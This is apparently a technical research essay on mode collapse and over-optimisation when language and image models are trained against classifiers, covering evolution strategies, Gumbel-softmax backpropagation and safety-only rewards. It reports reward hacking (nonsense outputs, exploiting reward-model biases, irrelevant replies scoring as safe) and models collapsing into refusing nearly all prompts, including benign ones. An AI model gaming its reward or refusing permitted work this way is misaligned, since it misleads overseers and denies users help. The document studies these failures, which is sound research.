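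Training on fixed data also weakens the self-reinforcement that policy gradients produce. In the earlier example, A, B and C start with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the classifier rejects only C. The first gradient step on the fixed data points in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. After that, REINFORCE samples from the changed policy, while the fixed dataset still has two copies of A for each B. In the simple softmax setting with exact gradients, training on the fixed data briefly raises the ratio of A to B to about 2.3 to 1, but the ratio then falls to 2.02 to 1 by 99% approval. Under the policy gradient, the ratio at 99% approval is 8 to 1.

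In practice the dataset is finite, so it can miss rare outputs. If the filtered model produces an output 0.1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 approved samples won't include it, though a language model may still learn to produce it from similar texts. When prompts are pooled, the prompts on which the base model is nearly always unsafe also contribute few examples unless the developer samples them more heavily, and these are usually the prompts that matter most.

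### Repeating the selection

Developers often repeat the process, as in STaR, sampling each round from the latest model. If the classifier gave only a pass/fail label and the model learned the distribution of accepted outputs perfectly, repetition would be harmless, because every sample in later rounds would pass.

Fits are imperfect in practice, and errors carry over because each round trains on samples from the previous round's model. Suppose the filtered model gives A and B probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, but by chance one round ends at 0.80 and 0.20. The next dataset will contain four As for every B, and a perfect fit to it preserves the error. Restarting from the base model's weights doesn't help, because the examples still come from the drifted model. Kruszewski and colleagues correct the error by weighting each sample by $p_*(y)/q(y)$, as forward KL requires. Here A gets a weight of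 0.83 and B a weight of 1.67, which restores the original 2 to 1 ratio. Calculating the weights requires the base model's probability for each output and an estimate of its approval rate, both of which a developer can usually get. But the weights can't restore an output that has stopped appearing in the samples.

Repeated selection also compounds when the score is graded. The best of four outputs, each of which was itself the best of four, is the best of 16. If the model fits its data perfectly each time, three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-64. In the example above, the probability of the output scored 0.99 rises from 10% to 34%, then 81%, then 99.9%, although no single round looks extreme and none uses a gradient of the score.

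### Mode collapse without reinforcement learning

A well-known early case of mode collapse came from this kind of training, although people first blamed reinforcement learning. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, was much more confident in particular outputs than the base model, even when the prompt asked for a random number. The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

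That explanation was wrong. janus added a correction to the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, citing evidence "from multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The observations still stood. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than their base models.

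The result that one round of selection preserves variety requires samples from the base model, so it may not apply here. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models, if any. Text-davinci-002 may therefore have copied a collapse that already existed in those models, some of which OpenAI may have trained with RLHF. Human raters may also have given top marks mostly to one style. The case shows that mode collapse can appear in a model whose own training involved no policy gradient, but it doesn't show which step caused it. RLHF may also cause collapse, since janus described it in models that OpenAI did train with RLHF.

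### How evolution strategies work

Unlike policy gradients, evolution strategies (ES) don't backpropagate even through the language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, who first released their results in 2025, used ES to train every weight of language models with billions of them. Each update has four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add random Gaussian noise to every weight, so that copy $i$ has weights $\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i$.
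2. Have each copy answer the training prompts, and average the scores of its answers to get $R_i$.
3. Subtract the mean of all the copies' scores and divide by their standard deviation, which gives $z_i$.
4. Move the original weights by the weighted average of the noise:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Suppose four copies have approval rates of 70%, 75%, 75% and 80%. Their normalised scores are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update adds some of the best copy's noise to the weights, subtracts the same proportion of the worst copy's noise, and leaves out the noise from the other two. On their main task, Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, $\sigma=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.0005$. Earlier work used 10,000 copies or more on much smaller networks.

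The method rests on the same identity as REINFORCE. A Gaussian centred on $\theta$ has a log-density whose gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)]=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon].$$

REINFORCE samples outputs, while ES samples sets of weights. ES therefore maximises the average score of randomly perturbed copies of the current model. If the perturbations are small and the copies sample their answers at random, this average is almost the same as the ordinary expected reward. For this reason, a commenter on the forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* doubted that ES would behave very differently from reinforcement learning. In the softmax example, the gradient of expected reward increases A's lead over B whether a developer estimates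 it by backpropagation or by adding random noise to the weights.

The name of the underlying algorithm, natural evolution strategies, can mislead because an exact natural gradient over *outputs* would keep A and B at 2 to 1. The algorithm uses a natural gradient over the Gaussian distribution of *weights*, which only changes the length of the step when the amount of noise is fixed.

Qiu and colleagues' design affects variety because their copies always choose the most likely next token, so each gives one fixed answer per prompt. If that answer is A, the score is the same whether sampling would produce B, another accepted answer, 30% of the time or never. The objective rewards widening A's lead over a rejected answer C, because noise might otherwise put C on top, but does not reward widening its lead over B. This removes one source of self-reinforcement, but changes to the shared weights can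 still raise or lower B's probability.

With yes-or-no labels, ES has the same problem as GRPO: if all the copies get equal scores, the batch provides nothing to learn from. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han give a formula for how often this happens. It depends on the model's accuracy, the batch size and how strongly the results of paired copies correlate. They use it to explain why training on right-or-wrong rewards often takes about 30 copies, while a smooth reward can work with one.

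### How well evolution strategies train

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and several versions of GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. ES had the highest accuracy for all seven models. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative. On mathematics benchmarks, ES-trained models performed about as well as strong published models.

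ES's lead over GRPO depends heavily on how well the GRPO baseline works. For the smallest Qwen model, one implementation of GRPO reached 0.5% at best and another 13.0%, close to the 14.4% for ES. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons. For Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, the two teams' ES results are close, at 16.8% and 15.2%, but their best GRPO results are 14.9% and 37.6%. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that a longer ES run beat GRPO on all four of their tasks. The two methods seem comparable in accuracy, with the better one depending on the task and tuning.

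### Evidence on reward hacking

Reward hacking, a form of over-optimisation, means raising the score in ways the developer didn't intend. The claim that ES leads to less of it comes from a single task. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, rewarding brevity but not correctness. Models trained using GRPO with a KL penalty weight of 0 or 0.01 sometimes produced nonsense symbols in place of words. Models trained using ES did not, although ES had no KL penalty.

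| Method | Reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.27 |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.81 |

The table shows averages over four runs per setting. At similar rewards, ES stayed closer to the base model, and its reward varied much less from run to run. But GRPO stopped hacking the reward once its penalty was large enough, so ES's advantage is mostly that it needed no penalty. The forum post, which summarises the first version of the paper, mentions a couple of hacked answers under ES.

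Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that ES needs a whole neighbourhood of good models, whereas a hack is often a narrow trick that slight changes to the weights would break. That is plausible for nonsense symbols, but the sceptical commenter in the forum discussion replied that hacks aren't generally more brittle than honest solutions. In safety training, for example, if a classifier approves every refusal, a model that refuses everything would probably keep refusing after a small random change to its weights, so averaging over nearby models wouldn't discourage that policy. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models trained with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, but they didn't test this.

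The follow-up studies by other groups measured accuracy, forgetting and coverage rather than reward hacking, but their results are relevant to the earlier finding of low KL divergence under ES. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, using GRPO without a KL penalty. On the first task, ES moved the output distribution by 0.21 nats and GRPO by 0.38, which fits that finding. But training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. The average change on other tasks, as a proportion of the change on the trained task, was more than twice as large under ES as under GRPO, with wide variation between runs. A developer who trains on risky prompts would therefore also need to check the model's answers to ordinary ones.

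Much of the change ES makes to the weights is noise. In directions that don't affect the score, the updates form a random walk, and Hoy and colleagues predict that its squared length will be $\alpha^2dT/N$ for $d$ weights, $T$ updates and $N$ copies. With 4 billion weights, $\alpha=0.00075$ and 30 copies, the predicted distance is 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the weights by less than 2.

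Researchers disagree about whether this drift damages the model. Abdi and colleagues found that scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% during a long ES run on Countdown, mostly after Countdown accuracy had stopped improving. GRPO caused no such decline. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples, and reports that models trained on larger sets mostly kept their other abilities.

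### Evidence on variety

A model can avoid hacking its reward and still give everyone the same answer, so variety has to be measured separately. For ES, almost all the evidence on variety comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. At $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy. At larger $k$, a model does well if it still tries several approaches on problems it often gets wrong.

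In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and found that ES usually overtook reinforcement learning from about $k=2$. With enough samples, some base models also overtook their reinforcement-learned versions, but none overtook the ES version. Across three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost the ability to solve 24 problems after ES and 106 after reinforcement learning. In more than a quarter of those 106 cases, the model gave almost the same wrong answer every time. ES also gained more new problems, 84 against 52, so its smaller losses weren't simply due to learning less. For the larger models, however, they compared ES with checkpoints that other teams had trained using their own recipes, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

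Ba and colleagues, a separate group, trained models with both methods using matched computation. The table gives average scores in percent across six benchmarks for the first three models and four for the last.

| Model | Pass@1: base, GRPO, ES | Pass@32: base, GRPO, ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0, 42.9, 41.5 | 80.2, 79.9, 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1, 47.1, 45.9 | 78.6, 77.0, 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1, 61.0, 59.6 | 83.0, 81.5, 83.1 |
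| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7, 52.9, 49.9 | 77.4, 78.0, 78.9 |

ES has the best pass@32 in every row, and GRPO has the best pass@1. This is the same direction that Hayes and colleagues found, but the differences are small. ES also improved single-answer accuracy less than GRPO did, and slightly reduced it for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of ES's advantage at $k=32$ may therefore come from having sharpened the model less. A fairer test would stop GRPO when it reaches the same accuracy as ES, then compare pass@32.

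Ba and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the advantage. Taking one answer from each of $N$ perturbed copies is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as taking $N$ answers from a single model with the same average accuracy. Users get only the central model, but the benefit carries over to it under extra conditions, including that its success rate stays close to that of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies.

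A more basic limitation for safety training is that pass@k can detect lost variety only when the model sometimes fails, and a model can collapse onto answers that all pass. For example, if a classifier approves refusals, a model that always gives the same refusal scores 100% at $k=1$ and at $k=32$. The mathematics results are a reason to try ES with a safety classifier, but a developer would have to count the different kinds of approved answer to find out whether it helps.

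## Backpropagating through the classifier

Instead of using evolution strategies, a developer who has the classifier's weights can backpropagate from its score, through the generated text, to the language model's weights. Sampled tokens have no derivative, so the usual method replaces them with continuous values, and the resulting gradient is only approximate.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

One way to sample the next token is to draw a random $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary, calculate the Gumbel noise $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and choose the token with the largest $\ell_i+g_i$, where $\ell_i$ is its logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The noise doesn't depend on the weights, but picking the largest value still makes the result jump. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the pick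 with a blend:

$$\tilde y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the blend is to a single token. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and noise of 0.2, 1.3 and −0.5, an ordinary sampler would pick the second token. The blend weights the tokens 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11 at $\tau=2$, and 0.02, 0.98 and 0.00 at $\tau=0.1$.

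A low temperature keeps the blend close to real text, but the blend then behaves almost like a switch, so its gradient is usually tiny and occasionally huge. Nel describes this as a trade-off in which lowering the temperature reduces the gradient's bias but increases its variance. High temperatures also cause problems. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which applies the method to a language model's reasoning about chess, a temperature of 8 produced incoherent output because the noise across a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens outweighed the model's logits. That experiment divided the logits by the temperature before adding the noise, so the temperature also affected which token scored highest.

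The classifier can take the blend as input if the weighted average $\sum_k\tilde y_kE_k$ of the tokens' embeddings $E_k$, called a soft embedding, replaces the embedding of a single token. The straight-through estimator keeps real tokens in the text and uses the blend only for the gradient. It feeds the classifier

$$y_{\text{ST}}=y_{\text{hard}}+\tilde y-\mathrm{sg}(\tilde y),$$

where $y_{\text{hard}}$ is the sampled token and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the classifier scores ordinary text. When the software differentiates, only the middle term counts, and the gradient flows as if the classifier had received the blend.

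### What the approximations get wrong

When the classifier receives a soft embedding, it scores the average of the token embeddings, but the developer wants the average score of the individual tokens. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, and the classifier rejects the tokens at −1 and +1 but approves the one at 0. If a model chooses evenly between the two rejected tokens, their average embedding is 0, so the classifier approves it even though it would reject either token the model could produce.

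Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, measure this problem by the distance from the soft embedding to the nearest real token. They reason that a reward model becomes less reliable further from real tokens because it was trained only on them. In the example above, the distance is zero because the blend lands exactly on a token that the language model never produces. This is much less likely when each embedding has thousands of numbers, but a small distance still doesn't guarantee a correct score.

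The straight-through estimator avoids the blended input but makes a different error. It measures the classifier's slope at the sampled token and extrapolates linearly to the other tokens. Suppose an unsafe token sits at −1 and a safe one at +1, and the classifier's probability of safety at position $e$ is $1/(1+\exp(-6e))$. The two tokens score 0.0025 and 0.9975, so switching to the safe one gains 0.995. But the classifier is so confident at both tokens that its curve is nearly flat there, with a slope of 0.0148. Extrapolating over the distance of 2 between them predicts a gain of only 0.03, which is about 34 times too small. A policy gradient uses the two scores themselves, so its estimate of the gain would be correct on average.

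A developer can fix this example by differentiating the classifier's log-odds, $\log(s/(1-s))$, which here is the straight line $6e$. But log-odds also stretch the differences between acceptable outputs, which can make the optimum less varied. With raw scores and $\beta=0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum shifts the odds between a text scored 0.95 and one scored 0.05 by a factor of about 8,100. Log-odds produce the same shift at $\beta=0.65$. At these settings, the odds between two acceptable answers scored 0.99 and 0.95 shift by a factor of 12 with log-odds, compared with 1.5 with raw scores.

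EntRGi, the method Tejaswi and colleagues propose, mixes the soft embedding with the sampled token's embedding at each position. The sampled token's weight is the entropy of the model's prediction divided by the maximum possible entropy. The method therefore uses mostly the sampled token when the prediction is uncertain, and mostly the soft embedding when the prediction is nearly certain, because the soft embedding is then already close to a real token's embedding. This reduces both errors but doesn't eliminate either.

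### A shared vocabulary

The weights of a blend refer to tokens in the generator's vocabulary, and the classifier needs an embedding for each of those tokens. Nel therefore requires the two models to share a vocabulary, which rules out most external classifiers. Qi and colleagues loosen this requirement with their token-matching matrix. Tejaswi and colleagues take a similar approach, assigning a zero embedding to any token that the reward model lacks. They tested this with a generator that shared 55% of its tokens with one reward model and 45% with another. Training still worked, but the gains were smaller.

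The missing tokens could have a disproportionate effect on safety. If a slang name for a drug is one token for the generator and three for the classifier, the classifier can process the word in finished text, but its gradient can't push the generator away from that token.

For a hosted classifier, a developer could train a differentiable copy on its labels and backpropagate through the copy. The policy would be exposed to the copy's errors as well as the original's. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that researchers have explored such surrogates for non-differentiable rewards.

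### GRADE

Nel's GRADE makes the most direct comparison with policy gradients for text. The task was to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The language model, Qwen3-4B, got the first sentence or two of a review and wrote up to 64 more tokens. The classifier used the same underlying model, with new output layers trained on 5,000 reviews, so the vocabularies matched. Each method ran for 250 training steps, with 16 outputs per step and a KL penalty weight of 0.1. Nel then tested each one on 25,000 reviews not used in training.

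| Method | Test reward | Standard deviation of gradient | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with soft embeddings | 0.590 | 68.44 | not given |
| GRADE with straight-through estimator | 0.763 | 0.003 | about 10 to 12 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given | fell during training |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | near 0 |

The straight-through version clearly raised the classifier's score fastest. The soft version had exploding gradients. Nel credits the low spread of the straight-through gradients for the result, but the spread means little without the average size of the gradient. Halving every reward would halve both without making training more reliable. The paper also labels the same figures as variances in one place and standard deviations in another.

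Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but after 250 steps it had only reached 1.82. The gradients therefore came from blends throughout, with weights spread out much like the 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11 above. Sentiment classification may tolerate this unusually well, since single words such as "wonderful" carry much of the sentiment, whereas the danger in a set of instructions depends more on how the words combine.

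The bigger problem is that the policies ended up at very different distances from the base model. REINFORCE barely moved and still scored 0.617, so the base model's average was presumably close to 0.6. If the classifier accepts about 60% of the base model's outputs, discarding the rest gives a KL divergence from the base model of only $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$ nats. The straight-through policy moved 10 to 12 nats, and the classifier still rejected many of its outputs. Keeping only one in 60,000 of the base model's outputs would give a KL of 11 nats. A KL that large could reflect severe mode collapse, but it doesn't prove it, because a policy can also move that far by writing texts the base model seldom produces.

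Including the KL penalty also changes which method did best on the stated objective. With $\beta=0.1$, a KL of 10 to 12 gives a penalty of 1.0 to 1.2, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1, since the reward is a probability. The straight-through policy's penalised score is between −0.2 and −0.4, compared with about 0.6 for REINFORCE. On these figures, the untrained base model would have scored higher than GRADE. The reward comparison mainly shows that the straight-through policy moved much further from the base model in 250 steps than REINFORCE did.

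The policy-gradient baselines look weak too. PPO scored below a REINFORCE policy that had hardly changed, and 250 training steps with 16 outputs each provide only 4,000 scored samples. Nel didn't measure the variety of the outputs, and used the same classifier to train the policies and to score them on the test set. GRADE is therefore good evidence that straight-through gradients can train a language model quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about mode collapse or safety.

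### Image generators as a cleaner test

Image generation avoids most of these approximations. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, often 50, until an image is left. Pixels vary continuously, so the gradient of a differentiable reward can pass through the finished image and back through every step. The score-function estimator also works, because each step normally adds Gaussian noise and so has a known probability. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) uses this estimator to train on reward values alone.

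Two methods from 2023 established reward backpropagation for these models. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. Storing everything that backpropagation needs for 50 steps would have taken about a terabyte of graphics memory. AlignProp cut this to 15 gigabytes by training small added weight matrices instead of the full model and recomputing intermediate results when needed. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRaFT and a variant that uses less compute because it backpropagates through only the last few steps. Both methods reached higher rewards than reinforcement learning and took less time.

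AlignProp and DRaFT also collapsed. When AlignProp backpropagated through the whole chain, it produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs (passes through the training data). Prabhudesai and colleagues dealt with this by backpropagating through a random number of steps each time. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* shows a DRaFT model that lost diversity and generated one kind of high-reward image.

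Policy gradients also cause collapse in image models, although these cases gave backpropagation the reputation for it. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a face generator with DDPO and compared 1,000 of its images with 1,000 from the base model. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, and the new images clustered tightly around the base model's highest-scoring one. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) found that the region covered by a model's images shrank steadily during training with GRPO.

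*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loss under Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for a related type of image model, while the policy's entropy stayed constant. The entropy stays constant because a fixed schedule sets the noise at each step, so training can change where the images end up but not the entropy of a step. Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, but their own formula points to a simpler cause. The target of each update is the old policy tilted by the advantage, so probability shifts only where scores differ, and repeated updates with graded scores are enough to concentrate it.

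### Comparisons that measured diversity

In *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 for up to 200 updates with each of several methods. They measured diversity as the spread of images in the features of DreamSim, a network that compares images. ReFL, another backpropagation method, differentiates through one randomly chosen late step. The three GFlowNet methods, whose names end in "DB" or "GFlowNet", are designed to produce images in proportion to their reward rather than simply maximise it. The table gives the results for an aesthetic reward, averaged over three runs.

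| Method | Uses the reward's gradient? | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 5.83 | 35.9 |
| DDPO | No | 6.68 | 33.0 |
| Residual DB | No | 7.20 | 19.4 |
| DAG-DB | No | 7.73 | 15.9 |
| ∇-GFlowNet | Yes | 7.90 | 29.7 |
| ReFL | Yes | 9.53 | 8.2 |
| DRaFT, last step only | Yes | 10.16 | 4.2 |

DDPO had gained only 0.85 points of reward, compared with 4.33 for DRaFT, so its almost intact diversity may reflect less optimisation rather than an advantage of policy gradients. The middle rows give a more useful comparison. ∇-GFlowNet, which uses the reward's gradient, achieved more reward and much more diversity than either GFlowNet method that uses scores alone. Its target has the same form as residual DB's, the base model multiplied by a power of the reward, though residual DB's results varied a lot between runs. The choice of target seems to matter more than access to the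 gradient.

The ranking changed with a different reward, ImageReward. Residual DB, which does not use the reward's gradient, reached the highest reward, 0.65, and the lowest diversity, 25.5. DRaFT reached a reward of only 0.16 and kept its diversity at 37.3, close to the base model's 41.1. For a third reward, HPSv2, Liu and colleagues list a diversity of 3.49 for DDPO. This is probably a misprint for 34.9, because the reward had barely changed and the images were still statistically close to the base model's.

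Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) fill part of the gap with a longer DDPO run. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, they also trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on an aesthetic reward, and kept the last checkpoint from DDPO and from DRaFT before over-optimisation began. They measured diversity with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look.

| Method | Training | Aesthetic reward | Diversity |
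|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 5.40 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 400 epochs | 6.83 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 40 epochs | 7.22 | 0.46 |

DDPO took ten times as many epochs and lost about as much diversity for a slightly smaller gain in reward. The 0.02 difference in diversity is well within the variation between runs. A third method, TDPO, which also learns without the reward's gradient and was designed to resist over-optimisation, reached a reward of 6.78 with a diversity of only 0.39. The slower methods took longer to lose diversity, but they did not preserve more of it for a given reward.

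### Human ratings of over-optimised images

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, tested whether higher rewards meant better images. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a larger image generator, on the reward model HPSv2.1. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts. DanceGRPO is a policy-gradient method, and SRPO is the team's own backpropagation method.

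| Method | GPU hours | HPSv2.1 reward | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 480 | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 5.3 | 0.289 | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO all raised the reward without raising the share of excellent images. DanceGRPO used 20 to 30 times as much computation as the two backpropagation methods, with similar results. *GARDO* (2025) reports that GRPO without a KL penalty similarly reached a high target reward but did poorly on diversity and on quality measures it wasn't trained on.

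SRPO, which uses gradients, received the best human ratings. It scores each image twice, once with a desirable phrase such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one, and trains on the difference, so any bias that affects both scores equally cancels out. Training on the difference also explains why the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward didn't rise. Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and better implementations of those methods might do somewhat better, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gradient itself is at fault.

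They blame part of the over-optimisation on backpropagating only through the last steps, which determine colour and texture. Reward models have exploitable biases in these features. HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues, by contrast, found that backpropagating through every step led to one image for all prompts. These findings are compatible because early steps largely determine what an image contains. Backpropagating through them can erase the differences between prompts, while backpropagating only through late steps can still exploit the reward model's colour biases. Barceló and colleagues also trace DDPO's loss of diversity to the early steps.

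### Do gradients find a classifier's flaws faster?

The case against backpropagation is that the gradient pushes the policy toward any change that raises the classifier's score, including changes that have nothing to do with safety. Lee and colleagues describe the gradients of learned reward functions as sharp and brittle. By contrast, a policy gradient can reinforce an output that exploits a flaw only after that output has been sampled. If a meaningless phrase fools the classifier but appears in one output in a million, a run of 4,000 samples has a 0.4% chance of containing it.

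That argument is right about the speed of learning, but it needs qualifying for text. An exact gradient of the expected reward would also give a one-in-a-million output almost no weight, because it weights each output by its probability. The straight-through estimator can produce a stronger update because it is inexact. It uses the slope at a single sampled token to extrapolate a score for every other token in the vocabulary, and the extrapolated gain can be larger than any real score. The update can therefore raise the probability of a token that fools the classifier before the policy has ever sampled it, but it can just as easily be wasted on a token that wouldn't fool the classifier.

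Ziegler and colleagues provide some direct evidence that such gradients help people find flaws, since their highlighting tool for attacking a classifier uses the gradient at each token's embedding. For training, the best evidence comes from Tejaswi and colleagues, who worked with diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time. Before each round, the method takes a few gradient steps that shift the token probabilities towards a higher reward. The model then learns to imitate the resulting texts through ordinary supervised learning, so the reward's gradient affects the weights only through the samples.

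With the same number of training steps, this method raised the reward by up to 0.90 more than a version of GRPO that used only scores, a relative gain of 70%. It was faster in actual running time in only one of four settings, because differentiating the reward model takes extra computation. These gains are in scores from the same reward model that steered the texts.

Tejaswi and colleagues used a separate judge, LMUnit, to check for over-optimisation when steering a model without training it. The judge's ratings improved up to about three or four gradient steps per round and collapsed beyond that. On one of the three benchmarks, the reward was still rising at five steps, so a gradient can push text past the point where a higher reward means better quality. However, the experiment didn't push a gradient-free method equally hard, so it doesn't show whether gradients do more damage at a given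 reward or just reach that reward sooner. The evaluation also didn't measure the variety of the texts.

DNA design is more similar to text generation than image generation is, because DNA sequences also consist of discrete symbols. Lee and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate 200-letter sequences that a neural network predicted would be highly active in human cells. They checked the results with a second network trained on different data and a separate classifier for another biological property. DDPO and VIDD, two reinforcement-learning methods that use only the reward's value, produced sequences with high predicted activity, but the sequences were much less diverse and did worse on the separate classifier. Both methods over-optimised even without a gradient to guide them to the reward network's flaws.

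## What a safety classifier's approval selects for

Training against a safety classifier raises the probability of outputs that the classifier approves, whether or not it uses the classifier's gradient. The easiest output to get approved is usually a refusal. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful and fits any prompt, whereas a safe and useful answer has to suit the prompt and may need to leave out particular details. If the reward measures only safety, a model can therefore get the maximum reward on every prompt by repeating the same refusal.

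A light KL penalty does little to discourage refusing every prompt. Suppose the base model refuses a prompt 10% of the time. A policy that always refuses, with the same mix of wordings as the base model's refusals, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats from the base model. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.0023, so the policy scores 0.9977 after the penalty, higher than any policy with an approval rate below 99.77%. The filtered model still scores higher, but that only helps if training can find it.

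### Training on safety alone

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test in which the Qwen team trained the language model Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts, using an algorithm related to GRPO and their own guard model as the classifier. In one run, the reward was 1 if the guard labelled the output safe and 0 if the label was unsafe or "controversial". A second run used a combined reward, in which unsafe outputs scored −10 or less, refusals scored −5 or less, and a separate helpfulness model scored all other outputs. The team then tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, using two other models as safety judges. The table gives the results for models answering without visible reasoning.

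| | Original model | Safety-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard (general requests) | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The original model's output distribution can't explain a refusal rate of 96.6%. WildGuard labeled 64.7% of that model's outputs safe and 12.9% refusals, so at least 52% were safe without being refusals. Conditioning the model on approval only raises the probability of approved outputs, so it would have kept at least that 52%. With the stricter judge's labels, the figure is 35%. Qwen3Guard's own labels may differ from both, but training clearly removed most of the safe answers that weren't refusals. This is mode collapse in the sense used here, and the label reward did not prevent it.

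The refusals did not spread to every task. Scores on competition mathematics hardly changed, and the win rate on general requests fell by only a point. The effect on benign prompts in the safety test is less clear, because the Qwen team don't specify which prompts the refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 64% of the benign ones.

The results with the combined reward show that most of the prompts had safe alternatives to refusal, but the measured loss of safety depends on the judge. WildGuard classified 1.9% of outputs as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. A developer who trusts the stricter judge would consider this model meaningfully less safe than the one that nearly always refuses.

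A classifier that provides no gradient can cause the same problem. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model with GRPO on scores from OpenAI's hosted moderation service. When they used only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became very short. The model also began refusing harmless requests. The researchers point out that a blank response, or an irrelevant remark such as "Cocktails are sweet" in reply to a question about Molotov cocktails, would also get the maximum score, since the service scored only the answer.

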